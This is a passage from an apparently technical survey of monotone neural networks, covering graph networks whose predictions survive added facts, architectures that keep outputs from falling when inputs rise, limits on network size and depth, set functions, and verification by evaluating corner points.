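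A network could conceivably accept infinitely many unrelated patterns, which no single formula could list. The proof rules this out in three steps.

1. Start at a node and write down every path of up to L links, including paths that double back. Arranged by their shared beginnings, the paths form a tree of height at most L, called the unravelling. A network with L layers gives the node the same numbers in the tree as in the original graph, so it is enough to study trees.
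2. Among the trees that the network accepts, keep only the minimal ones, those that contain no smaller accepted tree. There are finitely many of them.
3. Write each minimal tree as a formula that lists the root's labels and says how many children of each kind it has. Join these formulas with "or".

The result describes the network exactly because the network accepts a node if and only if the node's tree contains a minimal one. The guarantee ensures that containing a minimal tree is enough for acceptance. The boxed-set network with the sum has two minimal trees, a liked book with one liked neighbour and an unmarked book with two liked neighbours. Joining them with "or" gives the formula above.

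The second step is the hard one. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau prove that any infinite sequence of trees of bounded height contains a tree that fits inside a later one. No minimal tree fits inside another, so there can be only finitely many of them. The proof starts with trees of height 0, which are single nodes, and works upwards. With d possible labels, there are only 2ᵈ kinds of node. A taller tree consists of a root and a list of shorter trees, and Higman's lemma extends this property from the shorter trees to lists of them.

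The bound on height is essential because, without it, there can be infinitely many trees, none of which fits inside another. One example is the set of paths of different lengths, each with a side branch at the root and another just before its far end. Locality matters too, since the Łoś–Tarski theorem, a similar result about embeddings for full first-order logic, fails when all graphs must be finite.

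*Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes*, a February 2026 preprint by the same two researchers, already contains this argument for directed graphs, as well as the logics for monotone networks with and without counting. The June paper adds the type of network for embeddings. The two papers are therefore stages of one piece of work, and neither independently confirms the other.

### Non-negative weights lose nothing

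If a graph network's predictions survive injective homomorphisms, some network with non-negative weights makes exactly the same predictions. Banning negative weights therefore rules out only patterns that can stop holding when facts are added.

We can see why by turning a formula back into a network. Let cut(x) be the truncated ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. If the network stores 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", it can compute each part of a formula as follows:

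| Formula | Number at the node |
|---|---|
| φ ∨ ψ | cut(φ + ψ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | cut(φ + ψ − 1) |
| ◇≥k φ | cut(sum of the neighbours' φ − (k − 1)) |

Every weight is 1, and only the biases are negative. The construction shows that a suitable network exists, though it may be much larger than the original and training may not find it.

The upper limit in cut(x) matters. Take the condition that at least two neighbours are owned or liked, ◇≥2 (Owns ∨ Likes). It holds for a book with one owned neighbour and one liked neighbour. It fails if one neighbour is both owned and liked and the other is neither. With plain ReLU and non-negative weights a and b, however, any bias c gives

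ReLU(a + b + c) + ReLU(c) ≥ ReLU(a + c) + ReLU(b + c)

The left side is the sum over the neighbours when the condition fails, and the right side is the sum when it holds. A monotone network that accepts the case where the condition holds therefore also accepts the case where it fails. More layers don't help, because the inequality holds at every layer. An unconstrained network can build the limit from two ReLUs, as cut(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), but the subtraction requires a negative weight, which a monotone network doesn't allow.

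The 2023 paper by Tena Cucala and colleagues requires activation functions with no upper limit and leaves open exactly what networks that aggregate by sum can express. For networks that aggregate by maximum, plain ReLU is enough to apply any program of tree-like rules that has no inequalities and derives labels.

Wałęga and Cuenca Grau's results cover networks with a fixed number of layers that classify single nodes with 0-or-1 labels. They don't cover link prediction, predictions about whole graphs, or networks in which every node also receives a summary of the entire graph. The graphs have undirected links of only one kind, although the two researchers expect directed links to need only minor changes.

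### Transitivity

Suppose a dataset contains In(Montmartre, Paris) and In(Paris, France). The rule

In(x, y) ∧ In(y, z) → In(x, z)

derives In(Montmartre, France). It is ordinary Datalog, so added facts never remove its conclusions, but neither of the usual ways to predict links can handle it.

Pair encoding creates nodes only for pairs that share a fact, and no fact contains both Montmartre and France. Even if one did, the network could check only that Montmartre is in some place and that some place is in France, not that the two places are the same.

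Scoring functions can rate the pair, but they compare two separate lists, so they have the same problem as in the SameAuthor example. If the data also contain In(Gion, Kyoto) and In(Kyoto, Japan), France and Japan get the same list, so a network that follows the rule also predicts that Montmartre is in Japan.

This argument doesn't depend on the signs of the weights, so an unconstrained network makes the same mistake on these four facts. If someone adds more facts about Japan, the unconstrained network may drop the false prediction, but a monotone network will always keep it.

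Morris and colleagues state the general limit for monotone maximum networks with increasing scoring functions. Such a network can follow a composition rule

R₁(x, z) ∧ R₂(z, y) → R₃(x, y)

only if it also follows a broader tree-like rule, such as

R₁(x, z₁) ∧ R₂(z₂, y) → R₃(x, y)

The broader rule has replaced the shared middle thing z with two unrelated ones.

TransE can represent composition in another sense. If the vector for R₃ is the sum of the vectors for R₁ and R₂, and the model fits R₁(x, y) and R₂(y, z) exactly, then it also fits R₃(x, z) exactly. But this applies to links that the model scores as true, which may differ from the links in the data, and TransE can't be monotone.

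Ordinary graph networks also fail to detect cycles when they classify nodes. Every node has two neighbours in both a triangle and a ring of six. If the nodes have no labels, their unravellings are identical, so the network gives the same answer in both graphs. It therefore cannot express "lies on a triangle", even though this property is monotone, since adding links never destroys a triangle.

A different encoding can let the network express transitivity. It gives every pair of things a node and makes (x, y) a neighbour of (x, z) whenever the data contain In(y, z). The node (Montmartre, France) then has the neighbour (Montmartre, Paris), which carries the label In, and one layer with weight 1 can copy that label. The k-GNNs mentioned earlier connect pairs in a similar way. The guarantee for added facts still holds if the encoding leaves out the label that k-GNNs give unlinked pairs, but the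 number of pair nodes remains a problem on large graphs.

### Reachability

Suppose France has the label EU, and we want to predict InEU for every place connected by a chain of In links to a node labelled EU. Adding links can't break an existing chain, so this prediction is monotone as well.

A network with L layers can follow chains of up to L links. If the label is L + 1 steps away, the place gets the same numbers with or without it. In modal logic, the pattern would need an "or" that never ends:

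EU ∨ ◇EU ∨ ◇◇EU ∨ ◇◇◇EU ∨ …

Adding layers raises the limit on chain length but does not remove it. Tena Cucala and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the rules equivalent to a network. These rules are applied for only one round, but reachability needs as many rounds as the longest chain has links.

Running the network repeatedly solves this problem. A one-layer network only has to predict InEU(x) when x has the label EU or a place containing x already has the label InEU. If the user keeps feeding the predictions back in as input, the label spreads along chains of any length.

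The guarantee also holds for the final result of repeated application. Let P and P′ be the final sets for two datasets D ⊆ D′. P is the smallest set that contains D and every prediction the network makes from that set. P′ also contains D and all of its own predictions, so P ⊆ P′. Repetition doesn't help with transitivity, because the usual networks can't compute even one step of it correctly.

### Negated labels

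Wałęga and Cuenca Grau widen the class of monotone networks by putting one unrestricted layer before the monotone ones. This layer maps the labels of each node, separately from other nodes, to any non-negative numbers. For example, it can output 1 for a book without the label Read. The network can then express patterns such as ¬Read ∧ ◇≥2 Likes, or ◇¬Read, which means "some neighbour is unread".

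Such a network can lose a prediction if an existing book gains a label, but not if new books or links are added. This holds even for new links between existing books, which the definition of an embedding doesn't allow. The first layer ignores links and everything after it is monotone, so an added link can't lower any number the network computes. The design would suit a shop that records a book's language and format when the book enters the catalogue, and later adds only books and links.

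Of the patterns at the start, this network can express "unmarried", but only if the data record marriage as a label on each person rather than as a link to the spouse. It still cannot express "exactly two children" or "an even number of neighbours".

### Maximum networks with negative weights

If a developer gives up the guarantee altogether, a maximum network can follow "unmarried" even when marriage is a link. As the previous section described, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau turn every such network into a program whose rules may contain "not". But it still can't follow "exactly two children", because the maximum over two identical children is the same as over three. A sum network with negative weights can. If n is the number of children,

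1 − ReLU(n − 2) − ReLU(2 − n)

is 1 when n is 2 and at most 0 otherwise.

A program with "not" can nevertheless be monotone as a whole. Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau give this example:

- P(x) → Q₁(x)
- not P(x) → Q₂(x)
- Q₁(x) → R(x)
- Q₂(x) → R(x)

Adding P(a) removes Q₂(a) after one round, but after two rounds the program derives R(a) with or without P(a). The programs for monotone maximum networks behave the same way. Their negated conditions check that no neighbour has a larger number than the one in the rule. Without these conditions, a rule may also use a neighbour with a smaller number, but in a monotone network this can only give a result that is too low. If that result still reaches the threshold, the network predicts the fact anyway, so these programs do not need "not".

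### Networks that match richer patterns

Deep Homomorphism Networks, another recent design, can detect triangles and other cycles. An ordinary layer collects numbers from a node's neighbours. A deep homomorphism layer instead has a pattern, such as a triangle with one corner marked x, and finds every way to match it in the data with x at the current node. For each match, the layer transforms each matched node's list of numbers and multiplies the resulting lists position by position. It then takes the sum, maximum or mean over all matches.

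ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Deep Homomorphism Networks over Relational Databases*, show that the maximum version matches a logic called the unary negation fragment. In this logic, "not" may apply to a statement about one thing but not to a statement about several. "x does not lie on a triangle" is allowed, so these networks aren't automatically monotone.

Local transitivity is one pattern that the maximum version cannot express. A node v has this property if, whenever v links to u₁ and u₁ links to u₂, v also links directly to u₂. To capture it, the logic would have to express the absence of a link between two particular nodes. The sum version can compare the number of two-step paths from v with the number of those paths that a direct link closes. The property isn't monotone, because a new link from u₂ to another node can break it.

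ten Cate and colleagues also tested the sum version on an artificial task. The networks had to find nodes on a ring of six in which every node also has a neighbour with no other links. The Deep Homomorphism Network reached an F1 score of 1.00. GIN, an ordinary graph network, reached 0.68, or 0.88 with pattern counts as additional inputs. The researchers had given the Deep Homomorphism Network the ring of six as one of its patterns, so the test shows that it can use a suitable pattern, not that it can discover one.

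The proof of monotonicity for ordinary layers also works here under similar restrictions. An added fact never removes a match. If the transformed numbers are never negative and never fall when their inputs rise, the same is true of their products. New matches then add only non-negative terms, so the sum and the maximum can't fall. If the later steps are also non-decreasing, added facts can't remove a prediction. The results of ten Cate and colleagues are about networks without these restrictions.

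Deep Homomorphism Networks still classify one thing at a time. Soeteman, ten Cate and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Relational Programs*, extend them to relations between several things. Their programs consist of Datalog-style rules in which every fact carries a list of numbers, and one rule is enough for transitivity:

NewIn(x, z) ⇐ In(x, y) ∧ In(y, z)

For each match, the program multiplies the numbers of the two In facts. It then adds the products of all matches with the same conclusion. If In(Montmartre, Paris) has 0.9 and In(Paris, France) has 0.8, NewIn(Montmartre, France) gets 0.72. If a second route, through another region, has the numbers 0.5 and 0.9, the total rises to 1.17. A neural network can transform the result before the next rule uses it.

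In these programs, whether a rule applies never depends on the numbers, so adding facts can't remove a derived fact such as NewIn(Montmartre, France), whatever the weights. But adding facts may change the derived fact's numbers, so the prediction can still disappear if the user accepts only facts that score above a threshold. Non-negative numbers and non-decreasing functions prevent this here too.

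A program without numbers is a set of ordinary Datalog rules that can't refer back to their own conclusions. Because the number of rules is fixed, the program can follow chains only up to a fixed length, so general reachability requires repeated runs.

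## Monotone networks for numerical inputs

A lender may want a credit score that never falls when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. Researchers were building neural networks with this property in the 1990s, long before the work on knowledge graphs. The input is a row of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), and a network f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where x ≤ x′ means that every number in x is at most its counterpart in x′. Often only some inputs have a known direction, and the requirement then covers only those. If the output should fall as an input rises, the developer can flip that input's sign.

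Perhaps the earliest monotone network was Archer and Wang's, from 1993, according to *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015). They trained it by giving less weight to examples that would have violated monotonicity. In 1996 Sill and Abu-Mostafa added a term to the loss that penalized violations, which makes them rarer but does not rule them out. Others required positive weights in a network with one hidden layer and a sigmoid activation.

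Non-negative weights and an increasing activation guarantee monotonicity. The proof is the same layer-by-layer induction as for graph networks, without the step about neighbours. Bahmani writes it out for a single input. Activations with negative outputs are also allowed, because no neighbours can appear. The difficulty came with ReLU, which largely replaced the sigmoid in ordinary networks.

### Non-negative weights with ReLU give only convex functions

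A continuous function f is convex if its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points:

f((x + x′)/2) ≤ (f(x) + f(x′))/2

Every ReLU network with non-negative weights is convex, for three reasons:

- Each input number is itself convex, with equality in the formula.
- Adding convex functions with non-negative weights and a bias gives a convex function. A negative weight would turn one of them upside down.
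- ReLU takes the larger of a convex function and 0, and the larger of two convex functions is convex.

Suppose the lender wants to score applicants by the weaker of two figures, income x and savings y, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The target min(x, y) is monotone. It is 0 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), but 0.5 halfway between them. If a convex network N is never off by more than e, then

0.5 − e ≤ N(0.5, 0.5) ≤ (N(1, 0) + N(0, 1))/2 ≤ e

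so e is at least 0.25, however large the network is and however well it is trained. The tiny network ReLU(x + y − 1) + 0.25 already achieves an error of exactly 0.25, so no larger one can beat it.

The same thing happens with one input. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives the square root as an example. Every such network is off by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1. Any function with diminishing returns has the same shape, such as a score that rises less with each further €10,000 of income.

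Monotone ReLU networks also cannot approximate some functions that are both monotone and convex. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that max(x, y) is one of them. Raising an input to such a network can switch a ReLU on but never off, so the network's slopes never decrease as its inputs rise. But the slope of max(x, y) in the x direction falls from 1 at (0.5, 0.2) to 0 at (0.6, 0.9), even though both inputs are higher.

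A short calculation gives an error of at least 0.25 here too. The ReLU inequality in the previous section, applied layer by layer, gives

N(1, 1) + N(0, 0) ≥ N(1, 0) + N(0, 1)

For max(x, y), the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. Four errors of at most e can close this gap only if e is at least 0.25.

### Why present-or-absent facts are different

A fact is either present or absent, so its input is 1 or 0. The argument about min(x, y) no longer applies, because it needs the point (0.5, 0.5). On the four possible inputs, min(x, y) means "and", which ReLU(x + y − 1) computes exactly, as in the boxed-set example, and max(x, y) means "or". The corner inequality still prevents a monotone ReLU network from computing "or" exactly, but a final threshold solves this, since x + y ≥ 1 exactly when at least one input is 1.

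These two pieces are enough for every monotone yes-or-no function of 0/1 inputs. Any such function has minimal sets of inputs S₁, …, S_m that force a "yes" when all their members are 1. For each set Sₖ, the network has one hidden neuron hₖ that computes the "and" of its members in the same way. The network answers "yes" if h₁ + … + h_m ≥ 1. This OR of ANDs computes the function exactly, and all its weights are 0 or 1, but it can be enormous. For example, if the answer is "yes" when at least one member of each of n pairs is present, there are 2ⁿ minimal sets, so the network has 2ⁿ hidden neurons.

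Even with a final threshold, a convex network cannot learn some monotone rules on numerical inputs. If it scores two applicants below the threshold, the applicant halfway between them also scores below it. The network therefore cannot learn to accept exactly the applicants whose income and savings are both at least 0.5, because it would have to reject (1, 0) and (0, 1) but accept (0.5, 0.5). This problem does not arise with 0/1 inputs, because none lies halfway between two others.

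The construction only partly covers graph networks. A sum over neighbours can produce values of 2 or 3 inside the network, which is why plain ReLU fails in the previous section's example of two neighbours that are "owned or liked".

### Architectures that avoid convexity

Sill's min-max network of 1997 drops ReLU and uses maximums and minimums:

f(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ · x + bₖⱼ), with every weight 0 or more

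The network takes the largest value in each group of linear functions, then the smallest of those values. With two groups, one containing only the function x and the other only y, the result is exactly min(x, y).

Min-max networks can approximate any monotone function g with bounded slopes. The construction uses many sample points a, each with its own group of functions. The group contains the constant g(a) and the functions g(a) + λ(xⱼ − aⱼ), one for each input j. Its maximum stays at g(a) while x ≤ a and then rises with slope λ. If λ is large enough, no group's maximum falls below g, so the minimum over all groups equals g at every sample point and stays close to it nearby.

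Min-max networks are hard to train because a single linear function determines the output for each example, and only that function's weights receive a training signal. *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Chilinski and Silva, 2018) cites a 2005 finding that they tend to take more computation to train than a simple network with constrained weights. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) reports that a smooth version from 2024 fixed the training difficulty.

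A lattice is a look-up table with interpolation. For two inputs between 0 and 1, the simplest lattice stores a value at each corner of the square:

f(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y)θ₀₀ + x(1 − y)θ₁₀ + (1 − x)yθ₀₁ + xyθ₁₁

The interpolated table is monotone exactly when its stored values never decrease along an edge as an input increases, so training has to respect four inequalities, such as θ₀₀ ≤ θ₁₀. Setting θ₁₁ to 1 and the others to 0 gives xy, which differs from min(x, y) by up to 0.25. Making the table finer by adding grid lines at 0.5 halves this error. Gupta and colleagues also pass each input through a learned one-dimensional curve first. Large tables take a lot of memory, and with 20 inputs even the coarsest has more than a million entries. Deep lattice networks use less memory by combining many small tables.

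Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, learn the slope of the function and integrate it:

F(x) = β + ∫₀ˣ g(t) dt, with g(t) > 0

Here g is an ordinary network with weights of either sign, and its last activation makes the output positive. Other inputs can enter g without constraints. If g(t; y) is close to 1 for t below y and close to 0 for t above y, then F is close to min(x, y).

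The guarantee covers only the input over which the network integrates. A computer also has to approximate the integral, which takes many evaluations of g for each prediction and more during training. Only the exact integral is certain to be monotone, and a crude approximation might not be.

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) add a linear term that outweighs any possible fall:

f(x) = g(x) + λ(x₁ + … + x_d)

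One design adds a linear term, λ times the sum of the inputs, to a network g. It restricts the weights of g so that g is Lipschitz, meaning its output changes by at most λ times the total change in its inputs. If the inputs rise by a total of s, g falls by at most λs while the linear term rises by λs, so the sum cannot fall. For example, with λ = 0.5 and g = −|x − y|/2, the sum is exactly min(x, y). Inputs with no required direction are left out of the linear term. The design limits slopes to 2λ, so a steep function needs a large λ. The design also depends on special activations.

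Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) keep non-negative weights but mix activations. Their layer computes

h = ρ(|W|x + b)

where |W| contains the weights without their signs, except that inputs with no required direction keep theirs. The activation ρ differs between neurons. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, describes the three versions: a convex function such as ReLU, a concave one, and a bounded one. The concave version is ReLU reflected through the origin:

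ReLU′(z) = −ReLU(−z) = min(0, z)

*Data-Driven Particle Dynamics* (Hernández, Win and colleagues, 2025) uses such layers in a particle model that obeys the laws of thermodynamics. The original proof that these networks can approximate every monotone function relied on the bounded neurons and required more layers as the number of inputs grew.

*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, by Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, showed in 2025 that the bounded neurons are unnecessary and that four layers are always enough. The activations only have to flatten out on alternating sides, as ReLU does on the left and ReLU′ on the right. Combining them gives

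ReLU(ReLU′(z − 1) + 1)

which is 0 for negative z, equals z between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 after that. This is the truncated ReLU that a monotone network cannot build from plain ReLUs. A large weight on z makes it almost a step, and a monotone network can approximate any monotone function with steps.

The same work implies that a four-layer ReLU network whose weights are all non-positive is monotone and can approximate every monotone function. This follows because flipping the signs of the weights before and after a ReLU, and of the bias between them, gives non-negative weights around a ReLU′ without changing the function. A four-layer ReLU network whose weights are all non-negative, by contrast, can represent only convex functions. But non-positive networks are hard to start training, because with positive inputs and biases of 0, the first layer outputs only zeros.

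Sartor and colleagues therefore let each weight's sign choose the activation:

f(x) = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. With ReLU as σ, a weight of 2 contributes 2 · ReLU(x), and a weight of −2 contributes 2 · ReLU′(x). Both rise with x, so the optimiser can change the weights without clamping or reparameterisation.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) introduces Max-Monotone Networks, which can also approximate every monotone function, and uses them to certify the safety of simulated systems with up to 13,659 state variables.

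### Accuracy on five datasets

Sartor and colleagues compared their design with earlier monotone methods. The COMPAS dataset covers criminal reoffending, and the others cover loan defaults, heart disease, blog comments and car fuel economy. The figures for the last two are prediction errors, so lower is better. XGBoost, which builds ensembles of decision trees, is the only method in the table that is not a neural network.

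| Method | COMPAS, accuracy | Loans, accuracy | Heart, accuracy | Blogs, error | Cars, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 68.5% | 63.7% | – | 0.176 | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 0.154 | 10.31 |
| Min-max | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 0.163 | 10.14 |
| Deep lattices | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 0.161 | 13.34 |
| Lipschitz plus linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 0.160 | 7.58 |
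| Mixed activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 0.154 | 8.37 |
| Activation chosen by sign | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 0.149 | 7.34 |

On COMPAS and the loan data, the best and worst methods differ by less than two points, and the old method of using non-negative weights with a sigmoid is within 0.2 points of the best. A richer class of functions evidently matters little there. It seems to matter more on the car data, where the newest design has 45% less error than deep lattices. The newest design's lead over the Lipschitz design is small compared with the variation between runs.

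These datasets also test the constraint only mildly, because just 4 of the 13 inputs in COMPAS and 8 of the 280 in the blog data have a required direction. The comparison does not include an unconstrained neural network, so it does not measure how the guarantee affects predictive performance.

Tan argues that a monotone network for credit scoring should be judged by whether it beats the pipeline lenders already use, rather than by how it compares with an unconstrained network. Lenders summarise payment histories by hand, for example as averages over recent months, and feed the summaries to tree ensembles with monotonicity constraints, so their pipeline is already monotone from end to end.

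Tan ran this comparison on synthetic data, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random bad case above a random good one. When the importance of old events faded at a rate that the hand-made summaries did not cover, a learned monotone summary raised AUC by up to 0.019. It differed from the strongest hand-made alternative by at most 0.004 at every fade rate tested. The network had a clearer advantage on inputs beyond the training range, where the trees' scores went flat and the network still ranked cases.

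### How large a monotone network has to be

A network may need far more neurons if every neuron has to be monotone, even when the function it computes is monotone anyway. Mikulincer and Reichman study this for neurons that output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a limit and 0 otherwise. Without sign restrictions, two layers of this kind can fit any finite set of labelled points. With non-negative weights, they cannot fit these four:

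| Point | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The values are monotone, because (1, 1) is above only (0, 0). If a neuron is on at (1, 1), then w₁ + w₂ reaches the neuron's limit. Twice the larger weight is at least w₁ + w₂, so the neuron is also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2). Neurons that are on at (0, 0) are on everywhere, so they add only a constant, which must cancel given the value at (0, 0). Therefore N(1, 1) ≤ N(2, 0) + N(0, 2) = 0, a contradiction.

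Mikulincer and Reichman use only the last three points and assume that the network adds no constant at the end. If the network can add one, the point (0, 0) is also needed, because a network that adds 1 for x ≥ 1, adds 1 for y ≥ 1 and then subtracts 1 fits the other three points.

A monotone network with four layers can fit any monotone data. We can sort the n data points by value, y₁ ≤ … ≤ yₙ, breaking ties so that no point comes before one that lies below it.

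1. For each data point and each input, one neuron tests whether the input is at least as large as the data point's.
2. For each data point, one neuron tests whether all of its comparisons succeeded.
3. Neuron i tests whether the input is above at least one of the points i, …, n.
4. The output adds yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁ for every neuron i that is on, with y₀ = 0.

At data point j, exactly the first j neurons of the third layer are on, and the steps add up to yⱼ. This takes dn + 2n neurons for d inputs. An earlier construction from 2010 needed d + 1 layers. A network fitted to a fine grid of points approximates any continuous monotone function, because between grid points monotonicity keeps both the network and the function within the same narrow range.

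The grid makes this expensive. If the function's slope is at most L and the error may be at most ε, the bound is

(d + 2) · (L√d / ε)^d

neurons. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 39 million for 5 inputs and 10¹⁶ for 10. This is only an upper limit, and unrestricted networks can also need many neurons when there are many inputs.

A monotone network needs about n neurons in its first layer to fit n points that lie in a rising chain and all have different values. Each monotone neuron can switch on only once along the chain, so k of them can distinguish at most k + 1 points. By comparison, unrestricted networks can fit n well-separated points with roughly √n neurons in total.

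Some monotone functions need exponentially more neurons in a monotone threshold network than in an unrestricted one. This result comes from the theory of logic circuits. Éva Tardos found a function of a graph, given as one 0 or 1 for each possible link, whose value never falls when links are added. A fast algorithm computes it, but a circuit with only AND and OR gates needs exponentially many gates. Mikulincer and Reichman extend this function to inputs between 0 and 1 with the same interpolation formula that lattices use. An unrestricted network can approximate the extended function to any fixed accuracy with a number of neurons polynomial in the number of inputs d. A monotone threshold network whose error is always below ½ needs at least e^(d^α) neurons for some α > 0.

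The proof runs the monotone network on 0s and 1s and rounds its output, which gives the Tardos function exactly. Each neuron can be replaced by a modest number of AND and OR gates, so a small monotone network would give a small circuit of these gates for the Tardos function, and no such circuit exists. Since the proof uses only 0/1 inputs, a threshold network that reads facts can have the same size problem, even though the convexity obstacle doesn't apply to it.

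Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, find a similar limitation in a practical problem. Each pair among n people has a weight, and the task is to choose pairs with the largest total weight, using each person at most once. This maximum total is monotone and convex in the weights, and a fast algorithm finds it. Maxout neurons output the largest of several weighted sums, so they can compute max(x, y) exactly, but a monotone maxout network still needs exponentially many neurons in n to compute the maximum total.

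Their proof rewrites the network as a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear inequalities. A neuron that takes the larger of two sums becomes two inequalities, one for each sum. This works only because non-negative weights preserve the inequalities from neuron to neuron. A small monotone network would give a small linear program for the pairing problem, which Rothvoß had proved impossible. Hertrich and Loho also show that any maxout network equals one monotone network minus another, each with as many neurons as the original, so monotone networks can compute everything maxout networks can if one subtraction is allowed at the end.

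Depth can be costly too. Consider the backlog of a queue, where xₙ is the work that arrives on day n minus the work that staff can do that day:

mₙ = ReLU(xₙ + mₙ₋₁), with m₀ = 0

Bakaev and colleagues prove that a monotone ReLU network needs n layers of ReLUs to compute mₙ exactly. A 2026 theorem shows that, without the sign restriction, two layers are enough for any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, including mₙ for every n.

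### Functions of sets

Some models take a set of items, each described by a row of numbers, and should never give a lower output when the set gains an item. This is close to monotonicity under fact addition, since a knowledge graph is a set of facts. The simplest construction is a sum:

F(S) = Σ φ(x) over all x in S, with φ(x) ≥ 0

*Monotone and Separable Set Functions* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2025) uses such sums to test whether one set contains another. The function φ can be a network with weights of either sign, as long as its output is never negative. Adding an item then never lowers F, although raising a number that describes an existing item may lower it.

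If F is monotone and outputs a list of numbers, then S ⊆ T implies F(S) ≤ F(T) in every position. A containment test also needs the converse, that F(S) ≤ F(T) in every position implies S ⊆ T, which Sarangi and colleagues call separability. With both properties, a shop could store one list per product and quickly find every product that has all the features a customer wants.

A single number can't do this, because one of any two numbers is always at most the other, while neither of the sets {a} and {b} contains the other. If there are n possible items, the list needs exactly n positions. Counts of how often each item occurs fill n positions and are enough. Now suppose the list has fewer than n positions, and let T contain, for each position, an item with the largest value there. Some item u is then missing from T. By monotonicity, F(T) is still at least F({u}) in every position, so T wrongly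 passes the test for containing u.

Shorter lists can work when the sets are small. For sets of at most k items, (k + 2)^(k+2) · log n positions are enough, which is 256 · log n for pairs. But if there are infinitely many possible items, such as all points in space, no list of fixed length works, even for sets of two.

Sarangi and colleagues therefore weaken separability. Every setting of the network's weights must still give a monotone function, but different pairs of sets may need different settings to tell them apart. One layer of ReLUs or sigmoids fails even this weaker requirement. Let T contain two points and let S contain only their midpoint. An increasing activation's value at the midpoint is at most the larger of its values at the two endpoints, so F(S) ≤ F(T) for every choice of weights, although T does not contain S. A hat-shaped activation, positive on one interval and 0 elsewhere,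 can be positive at the midpoint and 0 at both endpoints. Two layers of ReLUs can build such a hat if some weights are negative.

They tested both versions, called MASNet, on pairs of random point sets S and T, where S was a subset of T in half the pairs. When S had 10 points and T had 100, the hat version was right in 99% of cases and the ReLU version in 98%. Deep Sets, an unconstrained network that also adds up contributions from the items, was right in 54%, barely better than guessing. The Set Transformer, which uses attention and is not monotone, was right in 57%.

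The gap narrowed on harder data. For three-dimensional shapes, with 512 slightly shifted points in S and 1,024 in T, the ReLU version reached 72%, while the unconstrained networks stayed at 50%. The constraint made little difference when the task was to approximate a monotone function of a set instead of testing containment, with an average error of 0.0096 for the hat version and 0.0102 for Deep Sets.

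## Verifying a network through its monotonicity

A lender may want to prove that its credit score stays within certain limits for a whole group of applicants. If the score is a monotone function f, the proof takes two evaluations. Suppose that each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. These ranges form a box with lowest corner l and highest corner u. Every x in the box satisfies l ≤ x ≤ u, so

f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u)

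Neither bound can be improved, because f takes these values at the two corners.

### Two evaluations instead of a search

Let x be an applicant's income and y their savings, and take the small monotone network

f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 0.5) + ReLU(2x − 1)

A box contains all applicants with an income between 0.6 and 0.8 and savings between 0.3 and 0.5. The lowest score in the box is f(0.6, 0.3) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the highest is f(0.8, 0.5) = 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. If the lender approves scores of 0.5 or more, it approves everyone in the box. So errors of up to 0.1 in each input can't change the decision for an applicant at (0.7, 0.4). With 20 inputs, a box has over a million corners, but evaluating two of them is still enough to find the range of scores.

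The soundness test for rules on small graphs uses the same idea. Its test dataset corresponds to the lowest corner, and monotonicity extends the result to all larger datasets.

If a network isn't monotone, its outputs at the corners of an input region don't bound its outputs inside the region. For example, the function 1 − |x − 1| is 0 at both ends of the range from 0 to 2, but 1 in the middle. A general ReLU network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off neurons, and an exact verifier may have to search many of them. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that certifying robustness to small input changes is as hard as checking whether a trained network is monotone, and that the monotonicity check is co-NP-complete. A violation is therefore easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exists.

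If only some inputs have a required direction, corner evaluation settles those inputs, and the verifier still has to search over the rest.

### Bounds for functions that are not monotone

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) extends corner evaluation to functions that are not monotone. The network computes f = g − h, where g and h are monotone networks. Over a box with lower corner l and upper corner u, f is at least g(l) − h(u) and at most g(u) − h(l).

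These bounds always hold but may be loose, and their width depends on the choice of g and h. Here are two ways to write 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, where the true range is 0 to 1:

| g(x) | h(x) | Bounds | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 · max(x − 1, 0) | −2 to 2 | 4 |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | −1 to 1 | 2 |

No other choice gives a width below 2. The width is the total rise of g plus the total rise of h. The function climbs by 1, so g must rise by at least 1. The function then drops by 1, so h must also rise by at least 1.

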